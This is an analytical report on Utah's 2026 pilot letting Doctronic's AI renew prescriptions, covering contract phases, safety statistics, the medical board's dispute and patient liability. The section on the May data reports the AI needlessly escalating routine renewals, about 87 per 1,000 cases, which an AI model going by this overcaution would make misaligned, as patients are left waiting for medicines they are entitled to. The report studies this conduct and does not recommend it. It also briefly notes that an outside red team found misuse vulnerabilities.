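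The signed contract required 250 patients in total before phase one could end. Many accounts give a different rule. As early as 8 January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a doctor had to review the first 250 renewals in each medication category, and Medical Economics and Dinsmore described the same rule.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy confirms that the parties changed the contract, so each group of medicines now advances separately after 250 prescriptions within that group. The Office must still approve the move. It does not say when the contract changed. Doctronic may have followed this stricter rule voluntarily from the start, or the parties may have amended the contract before the announcement. In March 2026, Stanford Law School's summary still referred to the first 250 patients.

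The new rule is much better. Under the old one, 250 patients could have been spread over 192 medicines, so physicians might have reviewed only a handful of patients on blood thinners before the AI began renewing those drugs without prior approval. Now the AI could renew cholesterol drugs without prior approval while a physician still checked every renewal of a blood thinner.

The number of reviews this requires depends on how the medicines are grouped, and the Office does not define the groups in its account of the change. The nine classes in Schedule C would mean 2,250 reviewed prescriptions, while the 14 headings in Doctronic's public list would mean 3,500.

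Even a review of 250 cases in a group can miss a rare but serious error. By a common statistical rule of thumb, if reviewers find no such errors in a sample, the true rate could still be as high as three divided by the number of cases. For 250 cases that is 1.2%, or 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals. Fortune reported in January that the system could serve tens of thousands of Utah patients in its first year, according to Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz. The full review of the next 1,000 patients matters because it would reveal more of these errors.

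Doctronic has described less physician review in the second phase than its contract requires. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in phase one after seven months and that the company will sample 10% of cases in phase two. The contract requires physicians to review every case in that phase, and the Office's list of changes does not mention relaxing this requirement. If Doctronic reviewed only a 10% sample, about 900 of the 1,000 patients would not get the review required by the contract.

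### Reports, pass marks and changes to the AI

Each month Doctronic must report to the Office how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed with the AI in each group. Separate rates are useful because a wrong approval may harm a patient, while a wrong denial mostly causes delay, though delay can also harm a patient who runs out of an anticoagulant. The report must also cover complaints, trends the company's physicians have noticed, and a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases with the patients' identities removed.

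Doctronic must also report its results on the measures for each phase and any harm from a renewal that it becomes aware of. The contract sets no deadline for reporting harm, but in later pilots that let AI start new treatments, the Office requires a report of any severe adverse event within 24 hours. A final report on the Doctronic pilot, including any injuries and lawsuits, is due within 30 days after the contract ends. Schedule B also commits the company to sharing its performance results with the medical board.

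The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that the Office and Doctronic agreed to begin with core safety measures and add economic and public health outcomes later. That order is reasonable, but it delays evidence on whether the service helps patients take their medicines, which is the main argument for it.

The published version of the contract sets no pass marks for the measures it calls "benchmarks". It defines the agreement rate but doesn't state how high the rate must be before physicians stop approving renewals in advance, or how many serious errors would halt the pilot. Steinagel and Boyd told the medical board that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" in phase one, which leaves the two of them to decide what counts as consistent.

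For the pilots that let AI start new treatments, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed "hard stops", the conditions under which the AI must not proceed. Without a similar figure for Doctronic, outsiders can't tell whether a given result counts as success.

The contract also has no clause on changing the underlying AI model. Doctronic must follow the methods in Schedule B, and the Office director must approve any amendment to them in writing. But Schedule B describes "a multi-agent AI system" without naming a model or version, so Doctronic could probably replace the model without an amendment. The contract does not require the count of reviewed cases to restart after such a change.

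Schedule B provides for continual changes, including "feedback loops that incorporate clinical outcomes into AI training protocols". This is hard to reconcile with Doctronic's assurance to patients that it never uses their data to train AI models, unless the company can learn from outcomes without using individual records.

Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians judged some of its escalations overly cautious. That may well be an improvement, since needless escalations waste time, but a less cautious system is also more likely to approve renewals it shouldn't. The physicians' earlier reviews would be evidence about the previous, more cautious version. A better contract would require Doctronic to notify the Office of each significant change and rerun the earlier cases on the new version. For a new model, it would also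 require another round of physician review before renewals went out.

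## What has the Doctronic pilot shown so far?

Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600 renewals in Utah between January and September 2026, and the company reports no adverse events. Most of the evidence about the quality of those renewals comes from Doctronic, as did the evidence Utah had when it signed the contract.

### The study of 500 urgent-care visits

Doctronic attached one study of its AI to its proposal. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) compared the AI with clinicians on 500 telehealth visits from the first week of March 2025. All eight authors own equity in Doctronic, and two, Pavelle and Oskowitz, run the company.

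Each patient first answered the AI's questions by text, typically for about eight minutes. The AI then wrote a note with a history, at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician received this note, saw the patient by video and wrote a second note. An OpenAI language model later compared the two notes. It found the same leading diagnosis in 405 of the 500 cases (81%) and compatible treatment plans in 496 (99.2%).

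The clinicians saw the AI's conclusions before forming their own, which may have biased them towards agreement. The authors acknowledge this and say that their findings "show agreement, not accuracy", because nobody checked what later happened to the patients. Yet Doctronic's publicity piece, *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians in Real-World Test*, claims "accuracy matching that of experienced human physicians".

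One physician reviewed 97 visits in which the language model had found that the AI's and the clinician's leading diagnoses differed. (With 405 matches there should have been 95, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) The physician preferred the AI's note in 35 cases and the clinician's in 9. In another 36 the two diagnoses were actually the same, and the other 17 were too unclear to decide. The physician could tell from the style which notes the AI had written. In the main text of its proposal to Utah, Doctronic reported that its AI was superior in 36.1% of these cases, but didn't mention the 9 in which the physician preferred the clinician's note, or that the physician knew which notes were the AI's.

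Two sample cases in the paper show that notes can agree even when one lacks an important fact. A 66-year-old woman with a sore throat told the AI that her medicines had not changed recently, but the clinician learned that she had been taking the antibiotic Flagyl the week before. Both notes diagnosed thrush, and the language model scored them as a match on diagnosis and treatment. In the other case, the AI listed a cold as the most likely diagnosis for a 41-year-old woman and suggested amoxicillin only if a test confirmed strep throat. The clinician learned that her daughter had just been diagnosed with strep and treated the woman for it. The language model also rated those two plans as compatible.

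The missing antibiotic is the more worrying omission for a renewal service, because renewing a prescription requires knowing what else the patient is taking. The study did not test renewals, though. The most common complaints were sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis. About half the patients had two or more chronic conditions, but nobody asked the AI whether their long-term medicines were still suitable.

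The study also excluded visits with incomplete transcripts, so it probably left out patients who quit the AI visit partway. In the Utah pilot, most requests did not lead to completed renewals.

### The first five months

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received two monthly reports, which it found in substantial compliance with the contract. Neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in each case where a physician disagreed with the AI, none higher than "minor-to-moderate". An outside red team, which attacks a system to find its weaknesses, found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

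The Office published a fuller data sheet in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the remaining 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician then reviewed the case. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. All the reviewers were Doctronic physicians.

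These percentages have different denominators, so the table applies them to 1,000 imaginary cases. The 97% appears to be a share of the renewals that the AI recommended, and the table uses that reading.

| Decision by the AI | Physicians' view | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720 cases) | First physician agrees | 655 |
| | Only the second physician agrees | 43 |
| | Neither agrees | 22 |
| Escalate (280 cases) | Physician agrees that the case needed escalation | 193 |
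| | Physician finds the escalation overly cautious | 87 |

The AI and the first physician agreed in 848 of the 1,000 cases, or about 85%. This is the closest figure to the agreement rate in the contract, and it is well below 97%. More than half of the disagreements (87 of 152) were needless escalations. The Office called such overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

The 97% figure is also generous because a second physician saw a recommended renewal only if the first had not approved it. A second opinion could therefore raise the rate but not lower it. If second physicians had also checked a random sample of the approvals, they would probably have objected to some.

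The same gap weakens a claim that the Office made to the medical board. The State of Utah slides for that meeting report that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. This is the right comparison, but the slides give no numbers. In the May data, second physicians overruled the first in about two-thirds of the disputed cases, so physicians evidently differ over hard cases. To learn how often they differ in general, the Office would also need two independent opinions on ordinary cases.

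### What became of 2,317 requests?

Later data show that patients made 2,317 refill requests from January to September and that the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Doctronic reported the data to the state, the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained it, and the public radio station KUER published the story on 22 October 2026.

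That is at most about a quarter of requests, which seems hard to reconcile with the AI recommending renewal in 72% of cases. The 72% probably covers only cases that reached a decision. If the AI kept recommending renewal at that rate, 600 completed renewals would imply about 830 decided cases. Roughly 1,500 requests would then have ended before the AI decided anything.

Nonalgorithmic does not report why so many requests failed. Some patients may have lived outside Utah or asked for a drug that was not on the formulary, in which case the system was right to stop. Others may have failed the identity check or lost patience with the questions. The reasons matter because Utah justified the pilot largely as a way to improve access. A service that turns away most people who try it may still be safe, but it won't do much for patients who live far from a doctor.

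The published story also reports 13 reviewed renewals that raised safety concerns and in which two physicians both disagreed with the AI. It does not say how many renewals were reviewed, so the rate is uncertain. The rate would be about 2% if 600 were reviewed, and higher if there were fewer.

It is also unclear whether those physicians worked for Doctronic or for the state, which has recruited 10 volunteer clinicians to check the company's data. Doctronic says publicly that its results show 97% agreement with human doctors, and the 13 renewals that two doctors would not have approved may come from those same results. If the remaining 3% are the cases in which both of its physicians disagreed with the AI, 13 such cases would imply about 430 reviewed renewals, which is well under 600.

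The volunteers are better than no outside check, but they can only find errors that are visible in the Doctronic files they reread. Early in the pilot, the state had no plans for an independent evaluation, according to Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In October 2026, it also announced outside evaluators alongside a new group of clinical pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

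### How much can a clean record prove?

Doctronic claims that there have been no adverse events, which is broader than the Office's spring statement that nobody had reported a serious incident. After several hundred renewals of blood-pressure tablets and antidepressants, at least a few patients would normally have dizzy spells or dry coughs. The company presumably means it knows of no harm caused by a renewal.

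Even if no patient came to serious harm, there have been too few renewals to prove that the system is safe. If each renewal carries a probability *p* of serious harm, the chance of seeing no serious harm in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat a value of *p* as ruled out if it would make that outcome less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three.

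| Renewals with no serious harm | Highest rate not ruled out | Serious harms per 10,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 50 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The first row matches the 250 cases of phase one, and the third adds the 1,000 cases of phase two. These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But if the AI seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no such harm in 250 renewals and a 29% chance in 1,250.

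The limit also applies separately to each kind of drug. Five hundred uneventful renewals of cholesterol tablets are very little evidence about a blood thinner such as apixaban. If physicians have reviewed 250 renewals in the group that contains the blood thinners, the limit for that group is 1.2%, however well renewals in the other groups have gone.

Reviewing fewer cases raises the upper limit on the rate of any error that only a reviewer would notice. Doctronic plans to sample only 10% of cases in phase two, so reviewers would have read 350 cases by the end of that phase instead of 1,250. Finding no errors in those 350 cases would rule out only error rates above about 0.9%.

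The calculation also assumes that Doctronic hears about every injury and so can report it. A patient who bleeds internally goes to a hospital, where the staff may not know that an AI renewed the anticoagulant, or may have no reason to tell the company.

The cases are also not fully independent. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts", with many patients coming straight back to renew a second or third medicine. If the AI misses a patient's kidney disease, it may make the same mistake on each of that patient's prescriptions, so 600 renewals from 300 people are weaker evidence than 600 renewals from 600 people.

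A physician has had to authorise every renewal in phase one, so a clean record describes the AI and a physician working together. The physicians' objections and questions are better evidence about the AI alone. The first reviewer wanted to know more in 9% of recommended renewals, and neither reviewer approved about 3%. At a 3% rate, 10,000 unreviewed renewals would include about 300 that two physicians would have held back. By Doctronic's own risk ratings, few of these would do much harm, but the state has not published a check of those ratings.

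### Agreement and outcomes

The physicians in the May data judged whether a renewal was appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered. Their judgments are a useful test of the AI's reasoning, but they can't show whether it gathered the right information.

Suppose that Ruth, the invented patient who takes lisinopril, has weakening kidneys and rising potassium. She feels well and tells the AI so. The AI recommends renewing her prescription, and a physician reads her answers and agrees. The case counts towards the 91%, even if Ruth is in hospital a month later. A physician can also be too cautious and insist on a test that a patient doesn't need, and the patient can run out of tablets while waiting for it.

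To measure outcomes, Utah would have to follow patients for some months after a renewal. It could then compare their missed doses, blood pressure and hospital visits with those of similar patients who renewed through a clinic. Hayat and colleagues similarly recommended in 2025 that future studies follow up patients after their visits, and that they test clinicians who had not seen the AI's note. The pilot's published results include neither. The Utah Department of Commerce told the medical board that each of its agreements is "a controlled test", but the figures so far include no control group.

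There is even less evidence of benefit. In the spring, the Office had only anecdotes, such as praise for the round-the-clock service and choice of languages, and some pharmacists' comments that the service was convenient. The Office had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases, which the pilot has been slow to reach.

Doctronic and the Office both point to the harm to patients who don't take their medicines, which researchers have associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Faster renewals could prevent only some of these deaths. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, a share that includes patients who cannot afford the drug. Many others forget their tablets or stop because of side effects. The pilot could still do real good, but nobody can estimate how much until the state reports whether patients in the pilot take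 their medicines more regularly.

### The dispute over health records

Critics object that Surescripts, the prescription network the AI uses to check a patient's answers, gives it too little information. Jaiswal, Gorijavolu, Hernandez-Boussard and Celi wrote in *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription* (JAMA Internal Medicine, 31 August 2026) that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." According to Nonalgorithmic, they found nothing in the public materials to show that the system can see laboratory results or physicians' notes.

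The objection matters because once physicians stop approving each renewal in advance, escalation is the main protection for a patient whose condition has changed. An instruction to escalate when potassium is high doesn't help if the patient doesn't know the result and the AI can't look it up. A better language model would not solve this, because it would still lack the information.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) had already examined the question in a memorandum of 6 May 2026, a little over two weeks after the medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot, and agreed with much of the criticism. Surescripts supplies only "a fill record", whereas a full health record may contain recent blood tests, blood-pressure trends, a pregnancy, or a note that a specialist has stopped the drug. It might also show that a patient who takes an antidepressant has a new diagnosis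 of bipolar disorder, which the patient may not volunteer.

The Office argued that ordinary prescribers often lack these records too. Emergency doctors and telehealth companies regularly prescribe for patients whose history they cannot see. In busy practices, a covering clinician may work through a queue of refill requests with little individual review. Utah also lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill of many medicines without the prescriber's approval. Requiring Doctronic to obtain full records would hold the AI to a higher standard than these services meet.

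This is a fair point about current practice, but the Office itself identified its limits. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know the patient. Most of these prescriptions are also for short courses, while Doctronic renews long-term medicines, for which changes over time matter most. According to the memorandum, missing information has the most serious consequences in chronic care, which is what the pilot covers.

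The Office then considered three policies:

- Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it retrieved the patient's record or the patient accepted a free video appointment by the second visit.
- Doctronic would have to recommend those two steps, but a patient could refuse both and still get the renewal. The company would record the reason for refusing.
- The pilot would continue unchanged.

It chose the middle option partly to protect access. It cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary-care provider. Many of them would have no record to retrieve. But the stricter policy would have let these patients in after a free video appointment, excluding only those who refused both steps or could not manage a video call.

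The other arguments for the choice are weaker. The Office maintained that full records would add little safety because the formulary already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the formulary includes levothyroxine and spironolactone, which need such monitoring by any ordinary understanding of the term. The Office also relied on physicians' review of every renewal in phase one, but the records will still be incomplete after that review ends.

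In the same memorandum, the Office proposed stricter rules for certain drugs. Patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel would answer set questions about bleeding, recent procedures and interacting drugs, and any worrying answer would go to a physician. These patients would start with a 30-day supply, see a physician at about day 90 and have a physician's review twice a year. Doctronic would also need current laboratory values on file before releasing the drug. Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. The AI could not renew short courses of steroids by itself, and patients on long-term prednisone would need regular visits.

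For these drugs, the Office largely accepted the critics' argument. The proposal requires Doctronic to keep current laboratory values on file, which it cannot do without access to at least part of the record. However, the selection of drugs is uneven. It covers clopidogrel but not ticagrelor, which carries a similar bleeding risk, and chlorthalidone but not spironolactone, which can raise potassium to dangerous levels.

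Setting requirements drug by drug makes more sense than applying one rule to the whole formulary. Patients don't need a kidney test to renew melatonin, but for lisinopril the state could require a recent potassium result and send patients without one to a physician. Ruth might wait a few days for a blood test, but her doctor would have wanted that test anyway.

### Where the pilot stands

In July, while the pilot was still in phase one, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills.

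That looks optimistic given the number of renewals. Deseret News (2026) reported in April that the AI must refill at least 250 prescriptions in each of nine drug classes, or 2,250 in all, before it can leave phase one. With fewer than 600 completed by the end of September, no more than two classes could have reached 250. At that pace, the company would need almost three years to finish phase one, and the contract can last only two. Doctronic could reach the target sooner if it attracted more patients, if the state let it count requests the AI did not complete, or if it used the rule that lets each group of medicines advance separately.

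The contract's first 12 months ended on 24 October 2026, and it is not publicly clear whether the Office granted an extension. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, included Doctronic among the state's pilots on 9 October, and Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available on 19 November. Both accounts suggest that the pilot has continued, but neither mentions an extension.

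Without an extension, the Division's promise not to enforce the licensing law has lapsed, and Doctronic's final report was due by about 23 November. A full extension would run until October 2027, almost four months after Utah is due to repeal the law that authorises the contract.

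## Who decides whether an AI may prescribe, and who answers for harm?

Two officials, Boyd for the Office and Steinagel for the Division, decided that Doctronic's AI could renew prescriptions in Utah. The state's medical board advises the Division but has no vote on such contracts. In April 2026 most of its members asked the state to suspend the pilot, and Boyd and Steinagel refused the next day.

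### The medical board's letter

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote on 20 April that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was "already live and available for use". It strongly recommended immediate suspension "pending further discussion", but supported the legislature's wish to explore AI and offered to help the Office do so safely. The letter and the state's reply both give the date as 20 April, though some news reports say March.

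Eleven of the board's 14 members signed, eight of them physicians and three physician assistants. One clinician and the board's two public members did not sign. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic* incorrectly describes all 14 members as physicians.

Steinagel and Boyd answered in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

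| The board's position | The state's reply |
|---|---|
| The state should have consulted the board, and people with medical training must review such proposals before they start. | Several medical professionals reviewed the pilot before launch, and the state adopted many of the changes they suggested. |
| Every refill needs a clinical reassessment, or patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. | A physician reviews every renewal in phase one, and the AI must ask about side effects, interactions, allergies and whether the drug still works. |
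| "AI or other financial motivations" overrode the duty to protect patients. | The state has no interest in any company's finances and wants only to find the best policy. |
| The state should suspend the pilot. | The board's role is advisory, and the Office can change or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks. |

The first reply does not answer the objection, because Steinagel and Boyd showed that some clinicians had seen the plan but did not dispute that the board had been left out. The difference matters because the Office chose those clinicians, did not name them in the reply and could reject their advice. Boyd explained the pilot to the board in March 2026, about ten weeks after the state announced it.

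The state had a good answer on current clinical risk. In April, every renewal through the AI still required human review, so a suspension would have reduced the danger only a little. Its answer on future risk was poor, because the board was objecting to a programme designed to phase out that review, and the state gave no figure that would justify doing so.

The charge about money is the weakest part of the letter, because the board did not say whose motives it meant or offer evidence. Doctronic has a commercial interest, but that does not show that money influenced the state. Its founders told Fortune in January that they hoped to add new prescriptions in low-risk cases, such as antibiotics, if the system proved safe.

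Steinagel and Boyd also raised a procedural complaint in a footnote. Utah's public bodies must deliberate openly, and the two officials wrote that letters like this one "may only come out of public meetings". The board fixed the problem on 21 May by voting unanimously to ratify the letter, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). Boyd, Steinagel and Margaret Busse, who heads the Department of Commerce, attended. Both public members were also there and explained why they had not signed, though the minutes omit their reasons. The board then voted, also unanimously, to hold a separate meeting with the Office about how to regulate AI pilots safely.

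At the 18 June meeting, the board heard from outside experts. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for June record that the Federation of State Medical Boards, the boards' national association, had guidance for AI that assists a clinician but none for AI that acts autonomously. James Sutton, a physician assistant who had signed the letter, complained that the discussion had started with "how do we do this" rather than "should we do this". The chair, Alan Smith, asked whether the board even had the authority to propose a working group with the Office.

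### Could evidence ever justify removing the physician?

Two national organisations supported the board, but they asked for different things. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, backed the suspension on 13 May and urged the Office to defer to the board on medical questions. It also wanted every renewal to remain attributable to a licensed clinician who "meaningfully reviews patient-specific circumstances". However well the AI performed, that condition would rule out the pilot's third phase, in which most renewals would go out without a physician reading them.

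The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians, related specialists and medical students, urged the board on 25 June to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows that they are safe, effective and fair, with physician oversight and clear accountability in place. It did not ask for a suspension. The College did not consider agreement between the AI and Doctronic's physicians to be enough evidence, and wanted to know whether the AI misses important problems, wrongly denies renewals or serves some groups of patients worse than others.

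The College's position is easier to defend than Public Citizen's. If an AI renewed prescriptions more safely than busy clinics do, requiring a physician to review every case would add expense and delay and might leave some patients without their medication. The College's conditions also give the state something to measure, whereas Public Citizen's rule would leave nothing to test in the later phases.

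Both groups also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. Public Citizen feared that supervision would become "rubber-stamp approval". This concern seriously challenges the state's main defence, which relies on physician review in phase one. The pilot's figures are somewhat reassuring, because the first reviewer wanted more information in 9% of the renewals that the AI recommended. But physicians may grow less attentive after hundreds of uneventful cases, and a high agreement rate could then reflect weaker review as easily as a better AI.

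Not all independent opinion was hostile. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, published a commentary on the pilot in March, and Stanford Law School called Utah's programme "a measured step" in the title of its summary.

### Expertise and self-interest

Busse told Fortune that medicine has a crisis of cost and access and that "we desperately need technological solutions". Doctronic's founders, quoted in Fierce Healthcare, argue that "the status quo is the biggest risk", because patients already go without medicine when they cannot get a timely renewal. On this view, a state that waited for doctors' consent would give an established profession a veto over a cheaper competitor. Doctors earn money from visits to renew expiring prescriptions, and a $4 renewal by phone competes with those visits.

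Professional boards have abused their position before. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, tried to drive non-dentists out of the teeth-whitening business. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled against the board, holding that such a board is exempt from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. Utah's choice to let officials overrule its medical board is therefore reasonable in principle.

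Self-interest is a poor explanation of this letter, though. Everyone who signed it held a licence and the public members did not sign, but the public members were present for the unanimous vote to ratify it, and Public Citizen has no medical income to protect. The financial interest is also less clear than it looks. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* quotes the programme's website, which describes renewals as a large part of healthcare's "daily administrative load". If that is right, many doctors would be glad to hand them over.

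The clinicians knew something that the Office had missed. Before launch, experts consulted by the Office had removed several risky drugs from the formulary but left in flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. Members of the medical and pharmacy boards then publicly criticised its inclusion. Sixteen days after the letter, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cited those comments in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) and proposed removing flecainide and adding stricter checks for blood thinners and some other drugs. The objectors did not get the pilot suspended, but they made it safer.

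Board members also see how prescribers go wrong. At the May meeting they interviewed several clinicians on probation, heard about a supervisor's review of one clinician's charts and supported suspending one licence. An office that specialises in AI policy has no comparable experience. However, the Office receives Doctronic's monthly data and has read the results of attempts to break the system, while the letter contains no figures from the pilot. Steinagel and Boyd invited the board to examine agreement and escalation rates with them, which would give the board some of the data it lacks.

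The officials have their own interests in the pilot, though neither the Office nor the Division stands to profit. The law that created the Office expires in July 2027, and a successful pilot would be a good argument for renewing it. Boyd and Steinagel also signed the contract that the board asked them to suspend, so they were judging their own decision.

The legislature could deal with most of this by requiring the Office to show each medical proposal to the board before signing and to publish a reply to the board's objections. Doctors would still have no veto, but under such a rule board members would probably have spotted flecainide before the first patient enrolled.

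### One wrong renewal

Suppose the AI renews Ruth's lisinopril for 90 days when her potassium is already too high, and she is hospitalised with an abnormal heart rhythm. If her own doctor had made the mistake, she would know whom to hold responsible. In a JAMA Internal Medicine article summarised by Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues describe the usual line of responsibility as short: a named clinician, a licence, a board and a malpractice insurer. For an automated renewal, the line runs through the developer, a contracted physician, the state agency, the pharmacy and the patient.

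To win damages from any of the others, Ruth would generally have to show that they owed her a duty of care, that they fell below the accepted standard and that this caused her injury. The second point may be hard to prove, because the legal standard depends largely on what competent clinicians do. The Office argued in its May memorandum that covering clinicians often approve refills with little review of recent tests, and Doctronic could make the same argument in its defence.

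### Doctronic and its terms of service

The contract that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for operating and monitoring the service. It also provides that nothing in the agreement prevents an injured user from seeking "any legally available remedy" from the company. That clause only keeps the state's contract from limiting users' remedies. Users enter a separate contract when they accept Doctronic's terms of service, and in it they can sign away much of their right to those remedies.

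Doctronic used its early terms to disclaim almost all liability to users such as Ruth. In March 2024, before the pilot existed, Doctronic (2024) warned users that it was "often wrong" and did not practise medicine. When the Office reviewed the terms in May 2026, they still included a statement that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". They also limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, Ruth would have needed more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the limit above $200.

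The Office objected that Doctronic was making the kind of clinical judgements that expose any medical practice to malpractice claims. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the $200 limit for renewals. By then the pilot had been open to patients for four months, although the Office's application process calls for companies to submit their customer terms before signing.

Doctronic's *Terms of Service* had changed by late June, as follows.

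| Subject | Terms reviewed in May 2026 | Terms for Utah renewals since late June |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient relationship | Denied | Exists between the patient and the named physician |
| Malpractice | The company disclaims liability | The disclaimer is gone |
| Limit on damages | $200 or six months of fees, whichever is greater | The limits of the relevant insurance |
| Disputes | Individual arbitration | Individual arbitration, with 30 days to opt out |

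Jaiswal and colleagues wrote in August that Doctronic's terms denied a doctor–patient relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration. By then, the terms no longer denied such a relationship, and the cap had risen from $200 to the insurance limits. The arbitration requirement still applies, as the Office's memorandum had not asked Doctronic to drop it.

The new limit is far better for Ruth, but she cannot tell how much better. Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), but the terms give no amount. The terms also limit the company's "aggregate liability" for renewal claims, which could mean that all injured patients share one sum. Unlike a careless doctor, who usually harms patients one at a time, a bad software update could harm dozens in the same week and exhaust the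 policy.

Patients who used the service in its first months may be worse off. Doctronic treats continued use as acceptance of new terms, so someone who renewed a prescription once in February and never came back might still be bound by the old terms. A court or arbitrator could refuse to enforce a $200 limit on liability for a serious injury, but the patient would have to contest the limit before arguing the injury claim.

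### The physician, the pharmacist and the state

Doctronic's current *Terms of Service* count each renewal as the practice of medicine by the named physician, "whether or not that physician reviews an individual renewal". This helps Ruth with the first step of her case, because the physician can hardly deny owing her a duty. It also lets Doctronic argue that the physician treated her and that the company only supplied the technology.

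In phase one the physician's legal position is fairly ordinary. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts hold professionals responsible for decisions they confirm on an AI's advice. In phase three the physician may never have seen Ruth's name. Ruth would then have to argue that the physician was careless in adopting or supervising the protocol, or that the law should treat the AI's mistake as the physician's own.

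She could also sue Doctronic for designing or running the system carelessly. Mello told Marketplace that courts have not decided whether a company like this has the same responsibility as a prescribing doctor, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". Utah included liability rules in a November 2026 draft, which does not bind courts.

The physician faces much less risk of discipline than of a lawsuit. While the contract is in force, the Division has agreed not to act against a physician who merely serves as the named prescriber. Ruth could win compensation for that physician's negligence, and the Division might still take no action against the physician's licence. Doctronic has no medical licence to lose, so the state's main sanction against the company is to end the pilot.

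The pharmacist keeps the usual professional duties because the contract does not waive them. If Ruth's pharmacy had a potassium supplement on file and the pharmacist ignored the interaction, Ruth might have a claim. A claim against a pharmacist who had no access to her blood tests would be much weaker.

Drug makers and other clinicians could also face questions about liability. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug maker usually meets its duty to warn patients by warning the prescriber, who is expected to weigh the risks for each patient. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, argue that the doctrine works differently when AI assists a clinician and when it advises a patient directly. Doctronic's third phase fits neither case neatly, because a physician is named on the prescription but may never weigh the patient's risks. Etkin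 and Joralemon also suggest that malpractice law may come to require clinicians to ask patients about prescribing advice from AI. Ruth's regular doctor, who may not know about the renewal, could then face questions about not having asked.

The state is well protected. Doctronic has promised to cover claims against the Office and the Division, and if Ruth sued them, she would probably face a defense of governmental immunity, which often shields licensing decisions from lawsuits. The state, rather than Ruth, bears the risk that Doctronic or its insurer can't pay what the company promised.

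If Ruth forgot to mention her potassium tablets, the defendants would probably argue that she was partly to blame. If she knowingly concealed them, the terms could require her to cover some of Doctronic's costs. Apart from this narrow exception, the terms exempt renewal patients from indemnifying the company for malpractice or AI errors.

### Which remedies survive in practice?

Ruth's most useful remedy, and a workable one for a serious injury, is an individual malpractice claim against the named physician, the affiliated medical practice and Doctronic. She must first contact the company and give it 30 days to respond. If that fails, a single private arbitrator decides the case without a jury. The arbitrator must apply the ordinary law on liability, and Doctronic must cover costs that would make arbitration prohibitively more expensive than court.

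Ruth can keep her right to a jury only by mailing an opt-out letter to San Francisco within 30 days of registering or accepting the terms. Few patients are likely to do so while they feel well. A 90-day supply of tablets outlasts that period, so she could easily miss the deadline before she has any reason to opt out.

She can still sue in small claims court for minor losses, such as a few days' missed wages. But patients cannot combine their cases, even if one software error harmed all of them in the same way. When each has lost only a few hundred dollars, most will not file a claim, and the company may pay for only a small part of the harm.

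Each of these claims depends on records of what the AI asked and what Ruth answered. Public Citizen wanted medical boards to require such records, and Doctronic's contract with the state already requires a log of every decision. Doctronic has also improved its terms, which in June provided for deleting a user's content when an account closed but by November made an exception for prescription-renewal records. Ruth may still need an arbitrator's order to see the log, because the contract exempts the AI from the usual duty to make medical records available to patients.

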